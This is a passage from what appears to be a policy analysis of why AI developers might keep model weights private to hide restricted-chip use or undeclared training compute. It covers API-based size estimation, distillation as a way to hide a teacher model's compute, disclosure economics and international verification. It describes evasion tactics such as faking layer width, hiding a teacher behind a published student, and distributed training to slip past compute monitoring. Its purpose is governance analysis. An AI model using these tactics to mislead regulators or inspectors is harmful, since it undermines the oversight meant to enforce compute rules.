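OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. One defense the researchers had suggested, preventing users from combining a logit bias with output probabilities, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Another adds fake dimensions to the final layer, which they demonstrated by making GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. A developer under investigation could use the same trick to mislead outsiders about a model's width.

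This is a small example of companies restricting access because of what outsiders could learn. They were presumably protecting trade secrets rather than hiding a breach. They gave up little, because most people never used logit bias, though some customers used it to control a model's wording.

### Newer ways to estimate a closed model's size

Most commercial APIs now reveal at most the probability of the one token the model picked. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, show that this can still be enough to estimate the model's width. They build prompts from characters such as Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, so that no single next token is very likely and the model picks many different ones. They send each prompt up to a million times, keep the tokens that appeared in response to every prompt in a large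 set, and analyze the probabilities of those tokens much as in 2024.

They then use response times to estimate the number of layers. For a long prompt, the delay before the first token is roughly

T = βLℓ²d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the width. The constants β and α come from timing open models. An investigator who has estimated d can time prompts of several lengths, solve for L, and estimate the parameter count by assuming that the model has a standard design.

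In tests on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, the width estimates were off by 23% on average, and four were exact. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by about 53% on average when the researchers used the true width, and by about 65% when they used their estimate.

The method is also expensive. Finding the width typically takes about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $1.2 million at the $3 per million input tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3. The provider would surely notice billions of requests full of Braille and emoji, and an API that returned only text would block this step completely. The timing step needs just 10 million tokens, but Ellis and colleagues haven't tested it on mixture-of-experts models as companies deploy them, and most of the Chinese models at issue use that design.

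Two other methods need only text. Li asks models 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, such as when a little-known institution was founded. A model can't work out such a date by reasoning, so it must have stored the date to answer correctly, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

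An earlier version of Li's paper gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the scoring had not followed the paper's description and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the replication's estimate for the largest closed models to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The current version has better questions and wider ranges, but it still produces some odd results, such as an apparent drop in Claude Opus's size from 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes this to the newer model declining to answer more often. A developer that wanted its model to look small could train it to say "I don't know" more often.

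*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a model's minimum size. The method asks models for the next word at random points in 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet* and the Bible, because larger models memorize more of them. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters. When Nikolić tested the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the estimated minimums ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić assumes that developers aren't trying to evade the test. A developer that trains its models not to recite text, as Meta did with Llama, might also lower the estimate unintentionally.

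These results leave a closed model's training compute very uncertain. An investigator might estimate the model's size at 1 trillion parameters, give or take a factor of three, and assume that 5% are active and that the developer used 10 trillion to 30 trillion training tokens. The training compute could then be anywhere from 1 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a 27-fold range that includes the EU threshold. If the developer published the weights and the investigator confirmed that 50 billion parameters were active, the range would narrow to between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That whole range is below the threshold, so publishing would help this developer show that it hadn't crossed it.

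### What investigators lose when the weights stay private

With only API access, investigators mainly lose the hardware fingerprint. API users came closest to obtaining starting values in 2024, when Carlini and colleagues copied the final layer, but only up to an unknown mathematical transformation that mixes the numbers in each row. That layer has a row for every token, including unused ones, but training changes even the unused tokens' rows because the model learns to give those tokens low scores. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes a way to narrow down the transformation and infer something about the layer below. Nobody seems to have tried to identify a chip this way, and current APIs would make it much harder.

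Investigators also lose the ability to repeat each other's tests. Anyone who downloaded DeepSeek-V4-Flash can check its 445 matching rows years from now, but outsiders can no longer repeat the 2024 measurements of ada and babbage because OpenAI has deprecated both models and changed its API. A provider can also replace a model without telling anyone. Li cites an experiment in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama gave statistically different answers from Meta's published weights. The researchers could detect the difference only because they had those weights for comparison. A closed developer accused on the basis of API tests could say it had since changed the model, and few outsiders could prove otherwise.

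An API hides a model's ancestry less well. Li mentions a tool that identifies, with more than 95% accuracy, which of 42 known model versions an API is running. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the directions in which a model's scores vary can serve as a signature, although reading it takes more access than most APIs now allow. A company that secretly sold a modified copy of someone else's open model through an API would therefore still run a real risk of being caught. An outsider caught Anysphere doing roughly this with a Moonshot model, even though Anysphere hadn't published any weights.

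### What the developer gives up

A Chinese developer that switches to an API-only service loses foreign customers who distrust Chinese APIs. If it is as short of chips as Moonshot, it also loses the outside hosts that serve users for it. But it keeps full control over prices, can filter dangerous requests and can withdraw the model at any time.

A developer that closes its weights to hide its use of restricted chips might create new evidence. Without outside hosts, it needs more chips of its own to serve the same number of users, and those could be restricted too. Each additional purchase or rental leaves records, which prosecutors need more than they need a fingerprint.

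A Chinese developer could instead let a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon run the model under a private contract. It would reach customers who want an American host, and it would be safer from amateur investigators. But the host would have a copy of the weights, and the American government, the one the developer has most reason to fear, could presumably demand to see it.

### A small student can hide a large teacher

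A published student's weights reveal its exact size, and perhaps a rough token count, but neither includes the computing behind its teacher.

A student model with 10 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, to train. If its teacher had 300 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, training the teacher would take 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, 90 times as much. An investigator with only the student would see a model far below the EU threshold, although the teacher's training compute was more than five times the threshold.

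The investigator might suspect that a teacher exists if the student is unusually good for its size, as DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was, but would have only a vague idea of the teacher's size.

The student may not reveal which chips trained the teacher. At the average speed of the H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3, 1,000 chips could train the student in about 20 days but would need five years to train the teacher. A company could therefore train the teacher on restricted Blackwell chips and the student on a modest number of older ones. If the student started from its own random values, the published weights would match only the older chips. This wouldn't work if the developer made the student by cutting layers or experts out of the teacher, because the remaining weights could still carry traces of the teacher's starting values.

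A student model can carry other traces of its teacher. In mixture-of-experts models, for example, the student may divide text among its experts in much the same way as the teacher. Li cites a method that uses these patterns to detect distillation with over 94% accuracy, but that figure comes from research tests, and there seems to be no established error rate for accusations against real companies.

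### Rules that count the teacher

A regulator can partly close this gap by counting some of the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute the teacher uses to generate private synthetic text, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

Counting the compute used to generate the training text can greatly increase the student's total. A teacher uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates. If the 300-billion-parameter teacher generated all 10 trillion of the student's training tokens, that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as training the student. The table shows how the student's total depends on what the rule includes.

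| What counts toward the student's total | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 6 × 10^23 | No |
| Its training and the teacher's text, with nothing discarded | 6.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Its training and the teacher's text, with half discarded | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Its training, the teacher's text (nothing discarded) and the teacher's own training | 6.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

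The second and third rows follow the EU's approach. The same published student could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how much text the developer discarded. The Commission could not determine that amount from the student's weights, so it would have to rely on the developer's records.

The guidelines also exempt synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be indistinguishable from other public data. The developer in the third row could apparently bring its total back down to 6 × 10^23 by publishing everything its teacher model generated. Few developers would do this just to avoid a notification, because it would give competitors an expensive dataset.

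There are good reasons not to count the teacher's training in full. If one teacher had ten students, the same 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP would count toward each of them, and even a tiny model could be classed as posing a systemic risk. A company that distilled a competitor's model through an API wouldn't know how much training compute to declare for that model. It might not know how much compute generating the competitor's answers took either, but the rule on synthetic data, as worded, makes no exception for text from someone else's model.

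The drawback is that a large teacher model might not be counted at all. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a teacher it never sells. A rule that applied to every large training run, whether or not the model was released, would cover the teacher directly. Inspectors would need access to data centers or company records to enforce it, because the teacher's weights would not be published.

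### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta provided the best-known example of a developer releasing distilled models but not their teacher. In April 2025 it released the weights of Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion. *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance* reported that Meta had distilled both from Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes the process as codistillation.

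*Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, training took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the figure for the imaginary teacher above. Nobody could have worked out this estimate from Scout's weights, since even the active parameter count came from Meta.

Meta planned to launch Behemoth in April 2025, then postponed it to June and later to the fall or beyond, reportedly because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* adds that some people at Meta doubted whether the gains over earlier models were large enough to justify a public release. Meta doesn't appear to have published the weights since.

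Fear of forensic evidence is a poor explanation for this, since Meta bought its chips openly and chose to disclose Behemoth's existence, size and role as a teacher. The case does show that a developer can keep its largest model private and still get much of the publicity and use that come with open weights. A company that wanted to hide its teacher could release a student in the same way without saying where the training data came from.

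A developer can also distill another company's model. American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on outputs from Claude Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. In that arrangement, the developer of the student publishes its own best model, so distillation doesn't hide the chips it used. Distillation protects a developer from a hardware test only if the teacher is the model it wants to hide.

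### The four options compared

How much protection a developer needs depends on what it has to hide. An API-only service is enough to hide a fingerprint from the public, while a distilled release can hide a large training run and still give people a model to download. The table assumes that the developer trains any student model from its own random starting values.

| Option | Evidence exposed to outsiders | Benefit kept |
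|---|---|---|
| Full release | Exact size, any surviving hardware fingerprint, ancestry and hints about training data, all open to repeated checks for as long as copies exist | All the gains from open weights, though outside hosts can compete with the developer's API |
| API-only service | Capability, a rough size estimate and some signs of ancestry or distillation, but no direct access to starting values | API revenue and control over the model, but few customers who insist on running it themselves and no help from outside hosts without a private contract |
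| Distilled release | Everything in the student's weights, but only indirect hints about the teacher | Publicity, outside hosts and customers for routine work, plus the option of selling access to the teacher |
| Internal use only | Nothing from the model itself, though employees, chip sales and data centers can still provide evidence | Use in the developer's own research and products, including as a teacher, but no direct sales or public reputation |

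## When would fear of exposure tip the decision?

A developer that has broken a rule is better off keeping its weights private if publishing them would increase its expected penalties by more than it would gain. This is most likely for a state secretly breaching a treaty or a company with a large American business. It is less likely for a Chinese start-up that needs the publicity, at least while the US government rarely punishes the developers it suspects.

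### The decision rule

A developer should withhold its weights if

(p₁ − p₀) × L > G

where p₁ is the chance of being caught if it publishes the weights and p₀ is the chance if it keeps them private. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the added detection risk. L is the loss if caught. G is how much more full release earns than the best alternative, which might be an API-only service or a smaller distilled model.

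"Caught" means that an authority concludes the developer broke a rule. The authority may then do nothing, so L is an average over the possible outcomes. If a penalty would cost the developer $10 billion and there is a one-in-five chance that the government would impose it, L is $2 billion. Both probabilities cover the whole period in which exposure could still harm the developer, which may last years. G includes revenue, fame, recruits and political favor, all converted into money as best the developer can.

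An illustrative developer with G of $300 million and L of $2 billion breaks even when publishing raises its chance of being caught by 15 percentage points (300 ÷ 2,000). If that chance is 50% without publishing and 60% with it, publishing adds $200 million in expected loss (10% of $2 billion), so release still pays. If the chance is 10% without publishing and still 60% with it, the added expected loss is $1 billion and the developer should withhold the model.

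Nobody has published real values for these terms, but there are a few hints about L. Unemployment Labs think the Chinese developers' total spending on export-controlled chips is probably in the billions of dollars, so a developer that lost access to such chips could lose an amount of that order. But it might not lose access. An interagency panel in Washington approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. DeepSeek was already under public suspicion by then. For a developer in that position, L was much smaller than the penalty itself.

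The risk may not stay small. The reason for holding off was diplomatic, and a trade dispute could quickly remove it. A developer can't recall published weights if relations worsen, so it has to guess how future administrations, as well as the present one, will treat the evidence.

### What publishing adds to other evidence

Officials can also learn about a training run from intelligence sources, chip tracking, employee leaks or a data center's power use. Suppose these would expose the run with probability q, and that weight forensics would independently expose it with probability f. Publishing the weights then adds (1 − q) × f to the developer's risk of exposure, because forensics only matters if the other sources miss the run.

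If f is 50% and q is 10%, publishing adds 45 points. If q is 80%, it adds only 10. The illustrative developer, which breaks even at 15 points, should publish whenever q is above 70%. Better intelligence therefore weakens the case for withholding, even though it leaves the developer worse off. Total risk still matters for the earlier decision of whether to break the rule.

This assumes that each source of evidence is enough by itself. A hardware fingerprint may not be, since it doesn't show where the chips were. If a prosecutor needs both a shipping record and a fingerprint, better chip tracking makes publishing more dangerous. Suppose officials have an 80% chance of reading the fingerprint in published weights. If they have a 10% chance of finding the record, publishing adds 8 percentage points to their chance of having both. If they have a 50% chance of finding it, publishing adds 40.

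For American export controls, the first calculation is probably closer, because the Commerce Department can blacklist a company over a risk, without courtroom proof, and so may not need a fingerprint to complete its case. On November 23, 2026, it moved to add Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the Nvidia scandal, to the Entity List along with six other entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. According to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

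The listing also shows that penalties can fall on someone other than the developer. American companies now need a license to sell technology to Megaspeed (Bonifacic, 2026, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). A developer that rents computing power from a blacklisted supplier may find another, but the supplier could lose its whole business. A supplier might therefore insist that customers keep their weights private, and even a start-up that doesn't fear Washington could have to agree.

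### Smaller models and delays

Developers have more than two options, and the best one can change as the loss grows. In the next table, the same illustrative developer would earn $500 million from full release, $350 million from publishing a distilled model while selling access to the larger model it was distilled from, or $200 million from selling API access alone. The last three columns show these earnings minus the expected loss.

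| Option | Chance of being caught | Net if the loss is $200 million | Net if the loss is $600 million | Net if the loss is $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 60% | **$380 million** | $140 million | −$700 million |
| Distilled release | 25% | $300 million | **$200 million** | −$150 million |
| API only | 10% | $180 million | $140 million | **$0** |

With these numbers, the developer switches from full release to a distilled model once the loss passes about $430 million, and to an API once it passes $1 billion. Moderate fear might therefore lead developers to release weaker open models, but not fewer of them. If developers can remove the traces cheaply, they may do that instead of withholding anything.

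Fear can also delay a release that the simple rule would approve. Suppose publishing adds 20 percentage points of risk, and a developer thinks L is equally likely to be zero or $2.4 billion, depending on whether Washington starts to punish companies like it. The average loss is $1.2 billion, so publishing now is worth $300 million minus an expected loss of $240 million, or $60 million. In three months the developer will know which value of L is right, but the model will be older and full release will be worth perhaps $200 million. The developer should still wait, because it can then publish if there are no penalties and withhold the model if there are, which is worth $100 million on average.

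To outsiders, this looks the same as a delay for a safety evaluation, like the one MiniMax has announced for M4. They could tell the difference later if the developer published soon after a political decision rather than after the evaluation ended.

### When silence looks like guilt

So far, the developer loses only G by staying silent. Silence might also make people suspicious. Economists have long studied what silence reveals, often using the example of a seller who knows more than the buyer.

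*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, but can be vague. If the seller doesn't mention a number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller can predict this, and so might as well give the true number.

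Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Kevin Smith of Stanford, shows how disclosure by some people pushes the rest to disclose. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only those with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that the others average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs too. The remaining students then average 2.45, and those above that also reveal theirs. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain by revealing their average.

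AI developers clearly don't behave this way. If they did, those with lawful chips would publish their weights to show they had done nothing wrong, suspicion of the rest would grow, and eventually only the worst offenders would keep their weights closed. But OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed, and hardly anyone concludes from this that they use smuggled chips.

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model explains why, by adding a cost of disclosure. In the version that Smith teaches, someone with a value of x reveals it only if x is at least T, where

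T − c = the average of all values below T

and c is the cost. If revealing a grade costs the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, T is 2.6. A student with 2.6 who reveals it ends up with 2.3 after the cost, which is also the average of the students who stay silent. Everyone below 2.6 stays silent, including many whose grades are far from the worst. If the cost were a full grade point or more, nobody would reveal anything and silence would be no evidence at all.

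A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights to prove that its chips were lawful gives up its exclusive right to sell the model. For a leading closed laboratory, that loss far outweighs the benefit of being cleared, so we can infer almost nothing from its decision to withhold the weights. A company that normally publishes everything and has little API revenue to protect loses little by publishing and may even gain, so it is more suspicious if it suddenly stops.

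Better forensic methods could also make withholding weights look more suspicious. As Richardson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia later showed that people disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. But current methods are not very good at clearing anyone. A Hopper fingerprint doesn't rule out restricted chips, so even an innocent company can't prove its innocence by publishing its weights.

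*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives another reason that some people can stay silent. In the model that grew out of that paper, some managers have no information to reveal and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. If a fifth of the students in Smith's example had not yet received their grades, students with grades below about 2.6 could keep quiet, and employers would assume that the silent students averaged about 2.6.

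A developer that rented chips through an intermediary might be like the student without grades. It may not know whether the chips were lawfully exported, so it has no good evidence to offer, and a developer that knows it used smuggled chips can pretend to be equally ignorant. But Dye's paper concerns information whose release would change a company's share price without changing its future earnings, whereas publishing weights changes what the developer can earn. The cost of disclosure is therefore probably the main reason innocent developers stay silent.

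People may also be less suspicious of silence than they should be. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran laboratory experiments in which one player could reveal a piece of information to another or withhold it. The informed players tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback about what it had been. Officials who watch the same companies for years get some feedback, but only when the truth about a withheld model comes out.

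### What a withheld model implies

Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have broken a rule, and that 60% of these violators and 40% of the other developers withhold their weights. Then 12 violators and 32 innocent developers withhold them. An official should therefore put the chance that a randomly chosen developer has broken a rule at 12 ÷ 44, or 27%, if it withheld its weights, and at 8 ÷ 56, or 14%, if it published them.

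Withholding weights has raised the official's suspicion from 20% to 27%. That might justify a few questions but couldn't justify a penalty, since penalizing every developer with private weights would punish almost three innocent developers for each violator.

The chance that a developer with private weights has committed a breach depends heavily on how often innocent developers withhold theirs. If only 5% of innocent developers did, they would make up 4 of the 16 developers with private weights, and the chance of a breach would be 75%. If 80% did, the chance would be 16%, which is lower than before the official knew whether the weights were private. Officials should therefore compare a developer with others that have a similar business. If Moonshot kept its next flagship closed, it would stand out much more than ByteDance, which has always kept its main models closed and has a good commercial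 reason to.

Suspicion of developers who withhold weights can also favor release. In the illustrative case where publishing raised the chance of being caught from 10% to 60%, the developer should withhold. But if officials investigate anyone who withholds, and this raises the chance of being caught with private weights to 50%, publishing adds only 10 percentage points of risk and release becomes the better choice again. A government could therefore discourage secrecy by investigating closed developers more thoroughly, even if weight forensics did not improve.

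### Four developers with different stakes

The next table applies the decision rule to four kinds of developer and assumes that the first, second and fourth have broken a rule. All the figures are illustrative, and the last row puts a price on things that governments don't really measure in money.

| Developer | Gain from full release | Average loss if caught | Break-even added risk | Assumed added risk | Best choice |
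|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese start-up outside US jurisdiction | $300 million | $600 million | 50 points | 40 points | Publish |
| Multinational with US customers | $100 million | $2 billion | 5 points | 30 points | Withhold |
| US laboratory with lawful chips | −$1 billion | Almost nothing | None | About 0 | Withhold for commercial reasons |
| State secretly breaching a treaty | $1 billion | $100 billion | 1 point | 5 points | Withhold |

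**The start-up** has a lot to gain from releasing a strong open model, which attracts attention and outside companies to host it that the start-up couldn't get otherwise. American authorities can't easily fine it or summon its executives. They can put it on the Entity List, but Zhipu has published models and gained customers despite being listed. A listing also takes away less from a company headquartered in China than from one elsewhere, because the Chinese company already needs a license for advanced American chips.

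The $600 million in the table assumes a one-in-five chance that the government imposes a $3 billion penalty. The start-up's decision is fairly close, because it should withhold the weights if it thinks that chance is above one in four. A start-up that officials have already accused has less reason to change course. If publishing adds just 10 percentage points to its risk of exposure, it would break even only if exposure were certain to bring the penalty.

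A start-up may also be outside American jurisdiction only temporarily. Moonshot, for example, plans to take a share of revenue from American cloud companies, which the US government could cut off. As a start-up succeeds abroad, it becomes more like the multinational in its exposure to American pressure.

**The multinational** can already reach customers through its cloud, its API and its smaller open models, so it would gain little from publishing the flagship's weights and could lose much more. Unemployment Labs cite a Wall Street Journal figure of over $2.5 billion for some 36,000 Blackwell chips that ByteDance is to use in Malaysia. ByteDance could worry about losing access to them even if it has broken no rule. Such a company could also lose American customers, suppliers and investors.

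But a company with this much to lose may decide not to break the rule. Its weights are then safe to publish, and fear of exposure has made it more law-abiding without making it less open. The newest readable models from Alibaba and Tencent match Hopper, which fits this explanation, but the companies may also just have had plenty of Hopper chips. Looking only at withheld models would miss this deterrence.

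A **US laboratory** that bought its chips openly has nothing to fear from a hardware fingerprint. For the leading laboratories, G is negative because they earn more by selling access than by giving the model away. They would withhold their weights even if weight forensics did not exist. Evidence about training data or undeclared compute could affect a close decision by an American company that does want to publish, but California's $1 million penalty won't change a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

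**The state** is the easiest of the four to deter. If rivals might abandon a treaty over one proven violation, even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of proof can outweigh the prestige from an open model. A start-up that already faces a 90% chance of being caught may not care if publishing raises it to 95%, but for the state in the table the same increase has an expected cost of $5 billion. The state can also keep most of the political benefit by publishing other, innocent models instead.

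A state's refusal to publish is harder to interpret than a company's, though. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) studies a small country that may have acquired advanced weapons and a large one deciding whether to attack it. Some leaders of the large country would attack only if they knew the small one was unarmed, so an unarmed country has a reason to refuse inspectors. An armed country also has a reason to refuse, because admitting to the weapons might make it look like the sort of country that would share them with terrorists. Since both refuse, a refusal doesn't show whether the country is armed, even though inspections in the model are cheap and perfectly accurate.

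The main example is Saddam Hussein, who no longer had weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. A government with no secret AI program might similarly want its rivals to wonder whether it has one. The comparison is limited, since publishing one model's weights would not prove that a state has no other models. Still, it suggests that treaty partners would be wrong to treat every closed model as evidence of a secret program.

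### How large could the effect be?

Fear of exposure could have a large effect because only a few companies make the strongest open-weight models. When MiniMax compared its M4 with open-weight models, MiniMax and Moonshot, both already linked to Blackwell chips, took every first place. If fear led just these two to stop publishing their weights, the best model anyone could download would be noticeably worse, and outside hosts would lose two of their strongest products. A count of deterred developers worldwide would therefore badly understate the damage.

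Those companies may also be more cautious than the rule implies. Under the rule, a 10% chance of losing $2 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $200 million, but a founder whose company might not survive the larger loss would consider it worse. If the founder counts that loss double, an increase in risk from 50% to 60% costs the equivalent of $400 million, which is enough to make the developer in the first example withhold its model. Forensic methods will probably also improve, and every published copy will still be available to test, so a developer that estimates its risk from today's methods may be estimating too low.

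However, fear changes a decision only if several things are true at once. The developer must have something to hide and a decent alternative to publishing, other evidence must be unlikely to expose it, and a penalty must be likely and large. In the example with 100 developers, suppose that without fear of exposure, the violators would have withheld their weights 40% of the time, like everyone else. Fear then accounts for 4 of the 44 developers with private weights, and the other 40 had ordinary reasons.

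The penalties so far also suggest a small effect. The government has blacklisted suppliers such as Megaspeed and restricted chips for Chinese companies in general, and keeping weights private doesn't protect a developer from either measure. At present this seems the stronger argument, because the two companies that matter most have much to gain from publishing and have already been named. But it depends on Washington's restraint. If the Commerce Department blacklisted DeepSeek and cited its published weights as evidence, every other developer with a fingerprint to hide would have to raise its estimate of L.

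## How would an international agreement change the incentive?

Developers would have less reason to withhold weights if inspectors monitored chips and data centers, because a private model would be almost as exposed as a published one, but violators would have more reason to withhold them if inspectors mainly examined published weights. Researchers have proposed, in some detail, ways for states to monitor training that hardly use published weights. Governments have made much less progress. As of early December 2026, the United States, China and Britain are discussing incident alerts and general principles, and none of their public statements mentions a limit on compute.

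### Finding training that nobody declared

Undeclared training is training that a developer was required to report but did not. To find it, inspectors need to know what AI chips are doing, so the main proposals monitor hardware.

Baker and colleagues describe two jobs for inspectors. The first is to check that the training a state has declared happened as described and followed the rules. The second is to check that nothing large went undeclared, by accounting for the use of every known data center and ruling out hidden ones. Six layers of verification could do both jobs.

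| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total computing, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | Probably needs separate computers that both sides trust |
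| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by spying | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

States could use any one of these layers to verify compliance if they developed it fully. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work could start soonest because they need no new technology. A determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make much more progress on them.

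All six layers cover a model whether or not its developer publishes it. Examining published weights is not one of them. It would presumably count as open-source information, which Baker and colleagues mention, along with satellite images, as a less robust supplement.

Their proposal is meant for training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. By DePue's estimates, it would cover DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2,000–2,500 chips) but not MiniMax-M3 (500–600). Published weights might therefore be most useful for runs just below the scale that inspectors would monitor.

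Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centers because few companies make advanced chips and a developer can spread one training run across many buildings. Inspectors could begin immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. Later, servers around the world could roughly locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, since the delay limits how far away it can be. That would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

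Once inspectors know where the chips are, the owner has to explain how it used them. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of the work its chips do, inspectors repeat samples of that work on computers both sides trust, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for an illegal training run. The owner has to account for nearly all of its chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the owner could account for only 90% of them, the unexplained 10% would add up to 2.9 million chip-hours in four months, more than the 2.7 million it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

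A cheaper check is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Copies of a model exchange updates constantly during ordinary training, but they don't need to communicate with each other to answer users. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested this on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time but still leave room to generate text, images and video. Loading a model at the start exceeded the limit, so inspectors would need to make an exception for it. The test also used only four chips, far fewer than a real data center has.

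Developers might avoid monitoring by spreading a training run over many small sites that exchange updates only occasionally. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) modeled this and concluded that such runs could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, even if each site was too small to fall under any proposed registration rule. The model extrapolates far beyond published results, since the largest published run using the main method took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold.

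Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that their limit withstood a simple version of this method, but the limit can apply only in data centers inspectors know about. For hidden sites, Rahman considers bandwidth caps and internet monitoring ineffective. The more promising countermeasures are a chip registry, whistleblower programs, inspections of suspicious sites, and limits on how much unregistered computing power and memory anyone can hold. A registry helps because scattered chips work less efficiently, so an evader needs more of them.

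Published weights could also help inspectors find an undeclared training run. If a strong model appeared that no declared run could have produced, inspectors would know to look for an undeclared one. A developer that had hidden its training well would therefore have an especially good reason not to publish the weights.

### How a low ceiling would affect open weights

In 2025, Scher and other researchers drafted an international agreement with limits much stricter than those in any current law. As Rahman summarizes it, the draft would ban main training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP. States would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP but monitor them. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

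A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would stop law-abiding developers from training new frontier models, whatever the agreement's terms on publishing weights. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, took more than three times that much compute. A violator that published a new model like it would expose the breach, and even crude forensics might be enough to prove it. A model with 100 billion active parameters could train on only 1.7 trillion tokens before reaching the ceiling, about a ninth of what DeepSeek-V3 used, so a strong model of that size would be hard to explain without a violation.

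Smaller open models would still be allowed. The student model in the earlier distillation example, at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, would be legal but monitored, though its developer could no longer train the large teacher model behind it. The separate limit on fine-tuning matters because people already have copies of models that exceed the ceiling.

An agreement could also forbid developers to publish the weights of their strongest models, as some Chinese legal scholars have proposed for domestic law. Anyone can see whether a company has published a file, so enforcing the ban would take no forensic work. Fear of forensic evidence would then affect only decisions about weaker models, which developers could still publish. If the ban applied only to models far more capable than today's best, most releases would be legal, and developers with something to hide would still have to decide whether to risk publishing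 their weights.

### Violators would choose the evidence

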